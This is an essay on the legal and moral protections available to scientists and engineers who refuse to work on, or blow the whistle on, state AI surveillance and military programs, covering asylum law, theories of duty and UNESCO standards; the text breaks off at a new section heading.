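# International protection for scientists who refuse or expose state AI programs

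## Who needs protection, and from what

Scientists who refuse to work on a government's artificial intelligence (AI) project, or who reveal it, may face prison, ruin or worse at home. Other countries, universities and international bodies can help protect them, but most of this help was created for other groups. Refugee law dates from the years after the Second World War, some governments have offered visas to weapons scientists, and universities keep temporary posts for scholars in danger. A few proposals for AI treaties would add their own protections.

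Two groups may need protection. A refuser is a scientist or engineer who, for reasons of conscience, declines to take part in a program or leaves it, without revealing any secrets. A whistleblower is an insider who reveals wrongdoing or danger to an authority, an international body or the public. A refuser whose concerns are ignored may well become a whistleblower later, but the two acts carry different dangers, so a protection that suits one person can be useless to the other.

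### State AI programs

A state AI program is AI research or deployment that a government runs, commissions or directs, including work that private firms do for it. The definition has to be wide because governments organise this work in different ways.

Police in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region in China's far west, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch (2019) used procurement documents to identify its developer as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. The platform gathers data about residents and flags those it rates as potential threats. Human Rights Watch took apart the phone app that officers use with the system and reported that officials had detained some of the flagged residents and sent them to political education camps. The US Treasury has since sanctioned CETC. The company's staff also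 work in civilian research. According to the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, a senior CETC scientist has directed the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute since 2020. An engineer can therefore work close to such a program without joining the police or the army.

The United States buys much of its military AI from commercial firms. In May 2026, the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. These networks hold secret data and, at the higher level, the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

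Israel's Project Nimbus is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. Under this 2021 deal, worth $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon Web Services build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both firms from shutting the services down or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Nimbus as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. If Biddle's description is right, Nimbus is clearly a state AI program, whereas Google's would make much of it ordinary data storage and only the parts in which the Israeli state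 uses AI would count.

Companies employ the engineers in all three examples, so a definition limited to civil servants would miss most of the people at risk. Working for a company also gives little protection from the state, because the secrets belong to the government whoever pays the salary, and the government can prosecute a contractor for revealing them. Edward Snowden, who exposed the surveillance programs of the US National Security Agency, had been a contractor. The Hacker News reported in 2015 that he faced espionage charges and had spent almost two years in Russia. Some suppliers are based in another country. An investigation by the Associated Press (2025) found that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state". Their staff could have refused that work under American law, which is much safer than refusing it in Xinjiang.

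Some employees of private firms have already refused to take part in state AI programs. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, worked on AI for routing power through the electricity grid. Biddle reported that she stopped work the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, using up sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting the same deal from inside the company. Liguori gave up a job at what she had once thought "a dream company", but afterwards she could talk to reporters from her home in south London, and Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. An engineer who quits a state laboratory in an authoritarian country can't count on being able to speak publicly from home or influence a former employer in this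 way.

### Two engineers

Managers in such a laboratory might assign two engineers to a system for mass surveillance or for choosing military targets. One, the refuser, asks for other work and resigns when the managers say no. She takes no files and tells nobody outside what the laboratory is building. Her colleague, the whistleblower, stays long enough to collect evidence that the program is dangerous or unlawful, then passes it to a foreign journalist or an international body.

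A scientist who refuses to work on a state AI program stands to lose her job first. She may then be blacklisted, which can do more harm than in most trades because, where the government runs or funds the main AI laboratories, it can bar her from all of them at once. She may also face an exit ban, a government order that stops a person from leaving the country, because she knows about a secret system, even if she never discloses anything. Prosecution is less likely in her case, though officials who take refusal for disloyalty may look for a charge.

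A whistleblower risks all of this and a trial for breach of secrecy or treason. The case of Zhang Yabo, who was not an engineer but a policeman in Xinjiang from 2014 to 2023, gives some idea of the consequences. *Escaped Policeman from China Provides an Inside Look at the Police State* (Giesen, Obermaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that he began his escape in August 2025 near Neuschwanstein castle in Germany. After he asked for asylum, he said, the Chinese authorities froze his bank accounts, branded him a traitor and harassed his family (*New York Times*, reproduced in Humes, *A Xinjiang Police Officer*, 2026). Beijing has also charged him with endangering national security, according to *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026), a statement by the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, the advocacy group that published his testimony.

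A government can still punish a scientist's relatives after the scientist has fled. Li Chuanliang, a former Chinese official, went into exile, and the authorities seized his assets and detained more than 40 of his friends, relatives and associates, including his pregnant daughter. The Associated Press, which reconstructed the case from interviews and documents, found that the police had used facial recognition to track down even their taxi drivers. Three former associates died in detention. Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, use the term transnational repression for what states and their proxies do to silence, deter or punish dissent beyond their borders. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026), submitted as evidence to the Canadian board that decides refugee claims,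 treats threats against family members in China as a specific feature of how Beijing monitors its citizens abroad. A scientist who refuses to work on a program but keeps quiet about it probably puts her family at less risk than a whistleblower does, which lets her government use their safety to keep her silent.

To leave the country, both engineers need a passport, a visa and a border they can reach before an exit ban takes effect. The refuser may have months to arrange this, but the whistleblower has to leave before anyone publishes his evidence. Once abroad, they need legal status, because a tourist visa soon expires and their government can refuse to renew their passports. They also need to earn a living, which is difficult for specialists whose best work is secret and whose only referees are the managers they left.

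Leaving the country does not make them safe, either. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has named China, Russia and Iran as major actors in transnational repression, according to webindia123's *Germany names China among main actors in transnational repression* (2026). The agency has also warned that people who flee authoritarian countries may still face surveillance, threats and intimidation in Germany. Li told the Associated Press that men he believed to be Chinese operatives stalked him for months across several continents.

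### Asylum, non-refoulement and resettlement

Asylum is protection and permission to stay that a state grants to someone whose own country would persecute them. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to seek and enjoy asylum in other countries, except from prosecutions that genuinely arise from non-political crimes or from acts against the purposes of the United Nations. The main refugee treaties, the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol, set out who is a refugee and how states must treat refugees, but they do not require states to grant asylum. The *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), the UN refugee agency's guide for officials who decide claims, states that neither treaty deals with the granting of asylum.

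A refugee is a person outside their own country who cannot or will not rely on its protection because of a well-founded fear of being persecuted for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A person becomes a refugee as soon as they meet this definition, and the official decision only confirms that status.

An applicant must actually fear persecution, and the fear must have an objective basis. Evidence of what happened to colleagues or relatives can help establish that basis. Persecution has no agreed definition, but a threat to life or freedom on one of the five grounds always qualifies. Lesser harms may qualify if they are grave enough, such as, according to UNHCR, serious restrictions on the right to earn a living. The engineer who refused would therefore be unlikely to qualify as a refugee just for losing one job, but a ban from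 all skilled work might help her claim.

She would still have to show the nexus, a link between the persecution and one of the five grounds. Neither "scientist" nor "whistleblower" is one of those grounds, so both engineers would most likely have to argue from political opinion. The whistleblower must also show that he is fleeing persecution and not just an ordinary criminal trial. States also deny refugee status, under an exclusion clause, to people suspected of grave crimes such as crimes against humanity. This could exclude an engineer who had helped to build a system like the IJOP before she changed her mind.

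To qualify as a refugee, a person must be outside their own country, a requirement to which UNHCR says there are "no exceptions". Someone sheltering in a foreign embassy in their own capital does not meet it, because the embassy is on their country's territory. But a refugee need not have left out of fear. Someone who travels abroad for ordinary reasons and is put in danger while away, by events at home or by their own public statements, can become what lawyers call a refugee *sur place*. An engineer who speaks out while at a foreign conference might qualify this way. A person can qualify even if they hold a valid passport and left legally.

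The strongest obligation on the host country is non-refoulement, the rule against sending a person back to a place where they face persecution or torture. Article 33 of the Refugee Convention prohibits returning a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to a territory where their life or freedom would be threatened on one of the five grounds. It makes exceptions for a refugee whom the host has reasonable grounds to consider a danger to its security, and for one who has been convicted of a particularly serious crime and endangers the community.

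Governments sometimes deport people whom the rule would seem to protect. Arafat Adil's mother says that in July 2026 Germany deported her son, a 21-year-old Uyghur asylum seeker with Chinese and Turkish nationality, to China, where officers in Beijing took him into custody and questioned him (Mistreanu, 2026, *Germany has deported a Uyghur man to China, his mother says*). Neither government had confirmed her account when the story ran.

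Non-refoulement also does not give a person the right to stay. Guan Heng secretly filmed detention sites in Xinjiang in 2020, reached the United States illegally in 2021 and applied for asylum. Immigration officers detained him in August 2025, and the government tried to deport him to Uganda but dropped the plan after his case drew attention in Congress. In January 2026 a judge found that he had a well-founded fear of persecution in China and granted him asylum, the Associated Press reported. US approval rates for asylum had fallen to 10% in 2025, from 28% between 2010 and 2024, according to The Independent's *Chinese man who secretly filmed Uyghur human rights abuses granted asylum* (2026).

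Guan made his claim after he had reached the country whose protection he wanted. With resettlement, a government agrees to admit refugees, usually permanently, while they are still in another country that has given them temporary asylum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Refugee Resettlement* (2026), UNHCR usually registers the person, establishes or confirms their refugee status, identifies a need for resettlement and finds a country willing to consider the case. That country then makes its own decision on admission and runs its own security checks before the person travels. Refugees can't apply for resettlement and have no right to it, according to UNHCR's *Resettlement* page. UNHCR chooses the candidates, mostly by vulnerability.

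Resettlement places are scarce. UNHCR submitted 203,777 cases in 2024 but only 35,000 in 2025, after President Trump suspended the US refugee program and donors cut the agency's funds. UNHCR (2026) expects 2.4 million refugees to need resettlement in 2027, roughly seventy for every case it submitted in 2025. The Congressional Research Service lists "complementary pathways" such as private sponsorship, scholarships and labour mobility schemes, and a trained engineer might have a better chance through these than through standard resettlement. But neither asylum on arrival nor resettlement can help an engineer kept at home by an exit ban until she crosses a border.

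### The missing precedent

No publicly known case has turned up of an AI scientist receiving protection abroad for refusing to work on a state program or for exposing one. Such cases may still exist. A scientist who refuses and then leaves quietly on an ordinary work visa does not appear in asylum figures, and both she and her hosts have reason to keep her refusal private. A whistleblower's case should be easier to find, because whistleblowers set out to make information public.

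None of the closest cases clearly involves an AI researcher who sought refuge abroad after refusing or exposing work for a state. Guan documented the detention system but had never worked for it. Zhang was an insider who enforced the policy but built none of its technology. Snowden knew surveillance systems as an insider and found shelter in a rival state, but his disclosures concerned mass surveillance more than AI. Liguori and Turner are AI researchers who left over state contracts, but neither is known to have sought refuge in another country.

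Evidence on how protection works for people like the two engineers has to come from comparable groups. Weapons scientists have similarly dangerous knowledge, and governments have offered them visas and salaries because of it. Academics in danger have used rescue posts for decades, though most held no state secrets. Whistleblowers come largely from police forces and intelligence agencies, and their cases are the best evidence of what happens when an asylum seeker's own government calls him a criminal. Those cases are less useful for understanding the refuser, who has published nothing and may have no proof that anyone is after her.

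## Whether the duty passes to institutions when refusal costs too much

Without a precedent, the case for protecting an AI scientist who refuses to work on a state program, or exposes one, has to start from moral argument. It seems right that nobody should help to build a system that sends innocent people to detention camps. It is less clear that an engineer does wrong by staying at her desk when the alternative is prison for herself or her husband. Philosophers call the cost of a moral duty to the person who has to fulfil it the duty's demandingness. If the cost lets the engineer off, other people may have to act. The argument for this has four steps:

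1. People have a duty not to contribute to grave harm.
2. As the cost of fulfilling that duty rises, the duty weakens, or the person who fails in it has an excuse.
3. The harm is just as bad when the person who contributes to it has an excuse.
4. So anyone who can lower the cost of refusing, at modest expense to themselves, has a duty to do so.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. A harm can be terrible even if no particular bystander has a duty to prevent it, so the argument also needs a duty to help others when helping requires little sacrifice. Peter Singer famously defended that duty with the example of a drowning child whom a passer-by could save. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) describes the weaker of his two versions as requiring people to give until they would have to sacrifice something morally important. Lichtenberg notes in *Negative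 Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes the duty not to harm others, but the very existence of a duty to aid is controversial. Someone who rejects every duty to aid can agree that the engineer ought to refuse, and that fear may excuse her if she doesn't, and still deny that any foreign government owes her a visa.

### How much the two engineers have to bear

Refusing only requires an engineer to stop contributing to harm, and most people think duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. A woman may keep her savings when a stranger needs them, for example, but she may not injure a stranger to protect them. The threat of losing her job would therefore hardly excuse an engineer for designing a model that flags people for detention, while a credible threat to her child might. The size of her contribution matters too. A colleague who maintains the laboratory's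 payroll software adds so little to the harm that a much smaller loss could excuse him for staying.

The hardship a scientist would face for refusing can affect her duty to refuse in two ways. It may override the duty, so that she does nothing wrong by staying, or it may only excuse her, so that she still wrongs the system's victims but deserves little blame. For a duty not to harm, the excuse is more plausible. A man whom the police detain because her software flagged him has the same complaint whether or not she was frightened when she wrote it.

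A whistleblower has to do more than stop work, and philosophers disagree about whether he has a duty to speak at all. Delmas (2014) argues in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption* that he does. Citizens must report wrongdoing to the authorities only if the authorities have the will and the power to act on it. If the authorities lack either, a citizen who knows of serious government wrongdoing must tell the public instead, even if doing so is risky or illegal. The duty is stronger when the wrong is more serious and disclosure would do more good. The burden on the citizen can still override it, and Delmas holds that ordinary citizens "cannot be morally obligated to risk their lives" to report a crime.

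A promise of secrecy to an authoritarian government gives a scientist little reason to stay silent. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas 2015) sets three conditions for leaking state secrets in a democracy. The secret must concern serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to debate, the leaker must try lawful channels first unless they would be useless, and he must take care to limit the harm. Delmas sees no special need to justify a leak in an undemocratic state, though she grants that it raises "serious prudential dilemmas" for the leaker. Unless the secrets are dangerous in themselves, the main reason not to speak is what will happen to the scientist and his family.

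Ceva and Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty. It is a duty when it is part of an organisation's own practices of public accountability, where members answer to each other for how they use their positions. A secret state laboratory may have no such practices, and a whistleblower there would then be doing more than morality requires. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, also raises the possibility that whistleblowing goes beyond duty, because whistleblowers lose their jobs and sometimes go to prison.

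If Ceva and Bocchiola are right, the four-step argument doesn't apply to the whistleblower, because he has no duty for anyone else to take over. There is still a case for protecting him, because he gave people a warning they needed and they have reason to share the losses he suffered for it.

Most evidence on how much people suffer for refusing or speaking out comes from democracies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence the most common. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds cases the sources left unclear. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and 43–57% suffered harm to their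 careers. Four people, or 13%, received death threats. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on the report were each deterrents in over 40% of cases.

Beri and Baker included only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect, so these figures leave out people whom fear kept silent and refusers who resigned and said nothing. The lists also favour famous cases, which could raise the retaliation figure, since a persecuted whistleblower makes a better story. But 73% of the cases are American, which probably puts the figure well below what an engineer in an authoritarian state should expect. With a sample of 30, one case changes any percentage by about three points.

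### From an excuse to somebody else's duty

Few people would deny that a harm is just as bad when the scientist who contributed to it acted out of fear, but her refusal might not have reduced it. If the laboratory can replace her within a week, a foreign government that pays for her refusal does almost nothing for the people under surveillance. If she is one of a handful who can make the system work, her departure might delay it by a year. The case for making refusal easier in order to prevent harm is therefore strongest for the scarcest specialists and weak for junior staff.

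The junior engineer has a different claim. Her government is about to punish her for acting on her conscience, which is a reason to shelter her even if the program continues without her. The two reasons can lead a host government to choose different people. One that wants to slow a dangerous program will look for the chief designer, who may not be in danger yet, while one that wants to prevent persecution will start with whoever is closest to arrest.

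According to a 2021 reader's summary, Henry Shue's *Mediating Duties* (1988) starts from the premise that guaranteeing any human right takes effort and resources. This holds even for negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, because a community, usually a state, has to protect people from one another. Likewise, if engineers can't afford to refuse to build an unlawful surveillance system, guaranteeing people's right not to live under one costs money. Institutions can spread that cost among taxpayers. In a rich country, supporting an engineer who would otherwise be ruined by refusing would cost each taxpayer a fraction of a cent.

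### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The table shows what the engineer can expect to lose by refusing, measured in years of her present salary.

If she refuses at home, the state bars her from her field and she loses ten years' salary. She also faces a 20% chance of prison and a 15% chance that officials will punish her family, and she counts each as equal to losing 40 years' salary. Her expected loss is 10 + (0.20 × 40) + (0.15 × 40) = 24 years' salary.

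A visa cuts her risk of prison to 2%, but her flight angers the authorities and raises the risk to her family to 25%. Exile adds a loss of 3. A salary abroad reduces her career loss from 10 to 3. Moving her close family cuts the risk to relatives to 5%, and some risk remains because other relatives stay behind.

| Help on offer | Career | Prison | Family | Exile | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
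| None | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Visa | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 23.8 |
| Visa and salary | 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 16.8 |
| Visa, salary and family relocation | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 8.8 |

Suppose that, for a harm this grave, she is excused from refusing whenever her expected loss from doing so exceeds 12. The visa alone barely reduces that loss, because it moves most of the danger from her to her relatives. She is still excused if she also gets a salary. Only the full package brings the loss below 12, and then she ought to refuse. The package removes 15.2 of expected loss, so if it costs the host 4, it fits "modest expense" fairly well.

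The figures in the table apply only if she gets out. If the border police stop her, she might face a cost of 30, because the attempt itself looks like treason. Her expected cost stays at or below 12 only if her chance of getting out is at least 85%. An exit ban can therefore restore her excuse even when she has a generous offer abroad.

This result depends heavily on setting the limit at 12. With a limit of 20, the visa and salary would be enough, while with a limit of 8 the engineer would have an excuse even with the full package. Prison and lost salary probably shouldn't be added together on a single scale either. Delmas's rule about risking one's life instead excludes one kind of outcome regardless of the average. Under a similar rule for prison, the remaining 2% risk could still excuse the engineer.

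The example also supports the objection that offering refuge makes life morally harder for the people it is meant to help. Once the engineer has the offer, her excuse that she had no choice is weaker, and a court or an asylum official may ask why she stayed. Delmas accepts something similar for citizens who keep quiet about crime. She writes that they may be failing in their duty, especially if they overestimate the risk.

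An offer of protection can weaken an engineer's excuse for not refusing, but this is more a reason for hosts to make good offers than to make none. The offer weakens her excuse only if she knows about it, can reach the border and has grounds to believe that the host will keep its word. A scheme that admits three people a year hardly changes what anyone can expect of the other engineers in the laboratory. A well-publicised scheme might also lead her government to confiscate passports, which would make refusing harder for everyone who hadn't already left.

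### Who owes the protection

The persecuting state could prevent almost all the harm the engineer suffers for refusing, at no expense, by leaving her alone. It owes her that, and still owes it when someone else steps in. Finley argues that people who neglect a shared duty wrong both the victims they fail to help and those who have to do the extra work, a practice Finley calls "burden dumping". A government that drives out its scientists does something similar to the host country. Souter (2014) mentions in *Towards a Theory of Asylum as Reparation for Past Injustice* that legal scholars have proposed that countries of asylum should be able to claim compensation from refugees' home states.

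The engineer's duty not to build the system can't pass to a visa officer, who was never going to build it. She keeps that duty but is excused while refusing would require too great a sacrifice, and the host acquires a separate duty to reduce that sacrifice. If her duty had passed entirely to the host, she could work on the system with a clear conscience once the host had failed to help. Because she keeps it, she still has to take any chance to do less harm that requires little sacrifice, such as asking for a transfer when a vacancy comes up.

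Some theories of asylum give other states a reason to act that doesn't depend on slowing the program. *Persecution Complex* (2006), by the political theorist Matthew Price, contrasts two of them. In the humanitarian conception, people deserve asylum because they need protection from serious harm, whatever its source. The engineer would then compete for places with people fleeing war or famine, many of them in worse danger. Price defends a political conception, in which a state grants asylum to shelter people whom another state's officials have wrongfully harmed, and to condemn that state for the harm. On this view, asylum provides membership of a new country as well as safety.

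Price's account fits both engineers, since their own government would be punishing them for acting on conscience, but it fits the whistleblower better. He has already accused his government in public, and a grant of asylum would support his accusation. The refuser may have kept quiet to protect her parents, and asylum would draw attention to them by publicly condemning her government. A host state that cared about her safety might do better to give her an ordinary work visa and say nothing. Price's account also doesn't identify which state should take her, because any decent government could express the same condemnation.

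Souter's theory does identify particular states. He argues that a state owes asylum as reparation when its actions caused the refugee's loss of protection, it bears responsibility for that result, the refugee has suffered or risks unjust harm, and asylum is the most fitting remedy available. This responsibility requires a foreseeable connection between the state's actions and the result. His examples include military intervention and support for oppressive regimes.

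A rival state would probably not meet these conditions merely by spurring an AI program through competition. An arms race may explain why the laboratory exists, but an engineer's own government decides whether to jail her for leaving it. The case is stronger against a state that knowingly let its companies supply the surveillance equipment, as American companies did in China according to the Associated Press. It would be stronger still against a government that refused the whistleblower a visa after its agents had encouraged him to collect evidence.

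Souter (2014) points out in a blog post for the London School of Economics that people must repair harm they have done even at significant sacrifice to themselves, which isn't true of humanitarian duties. A state that helped to cause the danger therefore can't limit its reparation to what it can do "at modest expense".

Souter addresses some of the difficulties in *A Reparative Approach to the Injustices of Displacement* (Blog of the APA, 2026). The causes of displacement are often unclear, and he suggests that a political process involving refugees should allocate responsibility where science can't. If refugees don't want to live in the country that helped to uproot them, it can pay compensation while they live elsewhere. An AI scientist has an extra reason to want this, because moving to her government's main rival would make her look like a defector. The rival could pay for her to live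 in a neutral country. Souter also accepts that when resources are truly scarce, a more urgent need can outweigh a claim to reparation.

When neither the persecuting state nor any state that contributed to the danger does its part, only bystanders are left. Suppose ten countries could protect a hundred scientists, ten each, and nine refuse. Philosophers call the remaining ninety places slack and disagree about whether the tenth country has to take it up. Liam Murphy argues, in Finley's summary, that nobody ever has to do more than they would if everyone did their share, so the tenth country could stop at ten. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, concludes that when people who share responsibility for averting a harm don't do their part, taking up the slack is generally a humanitarian duty, which nobody may enforce, and not a duty of justice.

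Finley replies that the unfairness is real but comes from the countries that refused. The tenth country can complain about them, but the scientists they turned away have done nothing to lose their claim to help. Anja Karnein similarly thinks, as Finley reports it, that the unfairness should affect the compensation defaulters owe without reducing the duty to help. By contrast, Horton argues against Murphy in *Fairness and Fair Shares* that it is unfair to require more of people who have already done their part. According to Finley, Horton thinks this objection gets stronger as the slack increases and can eventually limit the duty.

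Finley's view seems more convincing here, mainly because few people are likely to need protection. Finley's own real-world example involved far more. After about 300 people drowned off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy ran a naval rescue program credited with saving about 200,000 people in a year, then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Italy could fairly say it was carrying too much, but a rich country that has taken in ten engineers can't plausibly say that about taking in one more.

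Employers can sometimes protect staff before anyone has to flee. A large firm can easily move an engineer to another project, and if Ceva and Bocchiola are right that accountability is an organisation's own duty, it must also give her a safe way to object. Beri and Baker recommend that governments prohibit employers from retaliating against whistleblowers. In an authoritarian state, though, the employer may be part of the danger, because it may be the government or depend on it for contracts. A foreign supplier has more freedom and can transfer an engineer to an office abroad before she refuses.

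The scientific community has a weaker obligation, or at least one that is harder to define. Delmas describes associative duties, which people acquire through their relationships and voluntary commitments. Scientists who publish with a colleague or train her may therefore owe her more than strangers do. They can vouch for her work when her managers won't and find money for a post, but they can't issue visas.

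With so many candidates, each can wait for the others to act, and the duty may go unperformed. *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions* addresses this problem for basic necessities. It argues that when a burden falls on humanity collectively, each individual has a duty to support institutions that share it out. For scientists, that would mean an office to which the engineer could apply, with a budget, a visa quota and a deadline for answering. Beri and Baker propose part of this by suggesting that American officials grant S visas, which are for informants and witnesses, to AI whistleblowers from abroad.

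## The right to withdraw and to report in international standards

In adopting the *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) in November 2017, UNESCO's member states agreed in principle that scientists may refuse to work on harmful projects and may report them. Under paragraph 16(a)(iii), researchers may speak freely about a project's ethical, human or social value. They have a right to withdraw, for reasons of conscience, from work that damages people's welfare, dignity or rights, or that is "dual use", and both a right and a responsibility to report their concerns.

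A researcher therefore may withdraw but ought to report, which is odd because reporting is usually more dangerous. Ceva and Bocchiola's view that a whistleblower in a secret laboratory does more than morality requires fits the risks better. The paragraph also doesn't specify who should receive the report, so a manager, a ministry, a UN body or a newspaper would all fit the wording.

Dual use usually means that a technology has both civilian and military uses. UNESCO's Recommendation doesn't define the term, but most AI research would qualify under the usual meaning, since similar image-recognition methods can be used to read medical scans or pick out targets. An engineer can withdraw from a dual-use project without first showing that it harms anyone, but she does have to show harm before withdrawing from a purely military project.

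The Recommendation applies to researchers regardless of their employer or the purpose of their work, so an engineer at a private contractor has the same rights as a professor. It also covers technicians, support staff and students who contribute to research and development. Development includes adapting, testing and refining a system until it is ready for practical use, which would cover the engineers who built the IJOP but probably not a policeman like Zhang. However, paragraph 1(d)(ii) lets each state decide who counts as a scientific researcher and what exceptions to allow, so a government could try to exclude everyone with a security clearance.

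Under paragraph 16(b), the people and institutions that employ, fund, govern or guide researchers should protect them from retribution and set up bodies, such as ethics review boards, to help them exercise their rights. But 16(b)(v) allows the same employers and funders to make exceptions to these rights and protections where they think it necessary, as long as they specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible". Nobody else has to approve the exceptions, so a surveillance laboratory could write into its contracts that staff on classified projects may not withdraw. The clause still helps an engineer whose contract contains no such exception, because she can argue that her employer never claimed one.

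In paragraph 31 of its Recommendation, UNESCO asks states to facilitate researchers' travel "in and out of their territory" so that they can take part in international science. This fits an engineer attending a conference better than one who plans to leave for good, but a blanket exit ban on a laboratory's staff plainly conflicts with it. A scientist could also cite the paragraph when asking another country for a visa, though little else in the Recommendation would support her request. UNESCO asks states to apply the Recommendation "within their respective territories", not to rescue scientists whom another state is punishing. It also asks them to counter the "brain drain", which a government could quote against a country that recruits its researchers.

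The 1974 Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers, which the 2017 text replaced, already allowed researchers to withdraw for reasons of conscience, but only as a last resort. The 2017 version drops that condition and adds the right to report. Azoulay (2018), then UNESCO's director-general, called the new version more explicit about human rights and ethical principles in her letter sending it to governments, *Certified copy of the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*. The World Federation of Scientific Workers states on its page for WFSW's *Declaration on the rights of scientific workers* (1969) that UNESCO largely followed its proposals in the 1974 version.

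### Recommendations and treaties

No government has a legal duty to do what the Recommendation asks. A UNESCO convention needs a two-thirds majority in UNESCO's General Conference and binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority and is not binding (Symonides and Volodin 1999, *UNESCO and Human Rights*). Member states must put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and report what they have done about it, even if that is very little.

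The closest binding rule is in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty whose parties undertake to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the treaty, listed the minimum protections this freedom includes, among them the freedom to question the ethical value of projects openly and the right to withdraw from them for reasons of conscience. The committee didn't repeat UNESCO's condition that the project must be harmful or dual use, but it also left out the right to report concerns and the protection from retribution.

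The general comment is also not a treaty, though the Global Campus of Human Rights describes it as "authoritative guidance" on complying with the Covenant. A government that has ratified the Covenant can dispute the committee's reading, but it still owes scientists some freedom.

Governments may limit that freedom. Under article 4 of the Covenant, a limit must have a basis in law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society" and be compatible with the nature of the right. The committee adds that the limit must be proportionate and the least restrictive of the available ways to achieve the government's aim. National security is not among these conditions, so a government would have to argue that making an unwilling engineer stay on a surveillance project serves the general welfare. Even then, it could usually give the work to somebody else, which would be less restrictive. A rule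 that she must keep the project's secrets after she leaves would be much easier to defend, so the Covenant gives a stronger case to someone who refuses the work than to someone who exposes it.

China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States has not. The committee holds that people should be able to enforce the right in national courts, but a Chinese engineer would have to ask her own government's judges to rule against a security program. She can't complain to the committee, because it hears individual complaints only against states that have accepted an optional protocol, and China hasn't.

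The committee also wants states to regulate what multinational companies under their control do abroad, and to provide remedies for victims. An engineer whose European employer sells surveillance tools to a foreign police force might be able to use this at home, but one at an American supplier could not rely on the Covenant against the United States.

### What governments report

According to UNESCO (2019), its secretariat collects reports from member states every four years and combines them into one document. A committee of the Executive Board, the group of states that oversees UNESCO's work, examines the document before it goes to the General Conference. The first reports on the 2017 text were due in 2021 and the next by 31 March 2025.

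Governments report to UNESCO on their own records. The questionnaire for the 2025 round relied mainly on "structural and process indicators", such as a country's laws and funding programs. UNESCO encouraged ministries to consult scientists, but it treated the government's answers as the official national report. A government could describe an exemplary law on research ethics while its police were holding an engineer who had tried to rely on it. The reports are therefore better evidence of the laws governments have passed than of whether anyone has withdrawn from a project and kept their job.

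The Executive Board examined the first round in 2021, according to the catalogue entry for UNESCO's *Aplicación de los instrumentos normativos, Parte III* (2021). Two years later, member states called for "a more rigorous implementation" of the Recommendation, especially on researchers' freedom and safety (UNESCO, 2024). The UN committee had a similar complaint about the Covenant, and wrote its general comment because science was among the subjects to which governments gave least attention in their reports.

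### UNESCO's program on the safety of scientists

In October 2023, UNESCO and the Netherlands held an online meeting with 36 states about threats to scientists. The following month, UNESCO's General Conference set up a program on scientific freedom and the safety of scientists. Eight countries, including Chile, Norway and South Africa, then proposed a Call to Action to guide it. Less than a third of UNESCO's members endorsed the program and the call. Denmark was one of about 60 states that did, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's commitment to Scientific Freedom and the Safety of Scientists* (2024).

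The draft call has thirteen points, mostly about better data, national laws and regular meetings of science advisers. It mentions freedom of movement and scientists who have fled conflict, but not the right to withdraw from a project or protection for people who report one. It would not create a fund or office that scientists in danger could apply to. The sponsors expected it to add nothing to UNESCO's costs and asked governments for voluntary contributions and seconded staff.

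Ukraine's national academy of sciences (NAS of Ukraine, 2026) reported that by 2026 the program had an international steering committee, which met on 12 March to prepare that year's main events. UNESCO scheduled a meeting in Paris for 8–9 June, where it planned to present a new tool for governments to assess their own policies on scientists' freedom and safety. After a two-hour public session, only member states and invited experts could attend.

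A tool like this could help a government that wants to protect its researchers but doesn't know where its laws fall short. A government with a secret AI program is unlikely to use it to identify its own failings. Scientists who refuse to work may also be hard to fit into the protection program. *Protecting Scientists Means Protecting Humanity's Future*, by Kenya's delegation to UNESCO, describes scientists working in war zones and scientists persecuted for their findings. An engineer who gets into trouble for refusing to do the research is in a different position.

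### The national-security gap in European law

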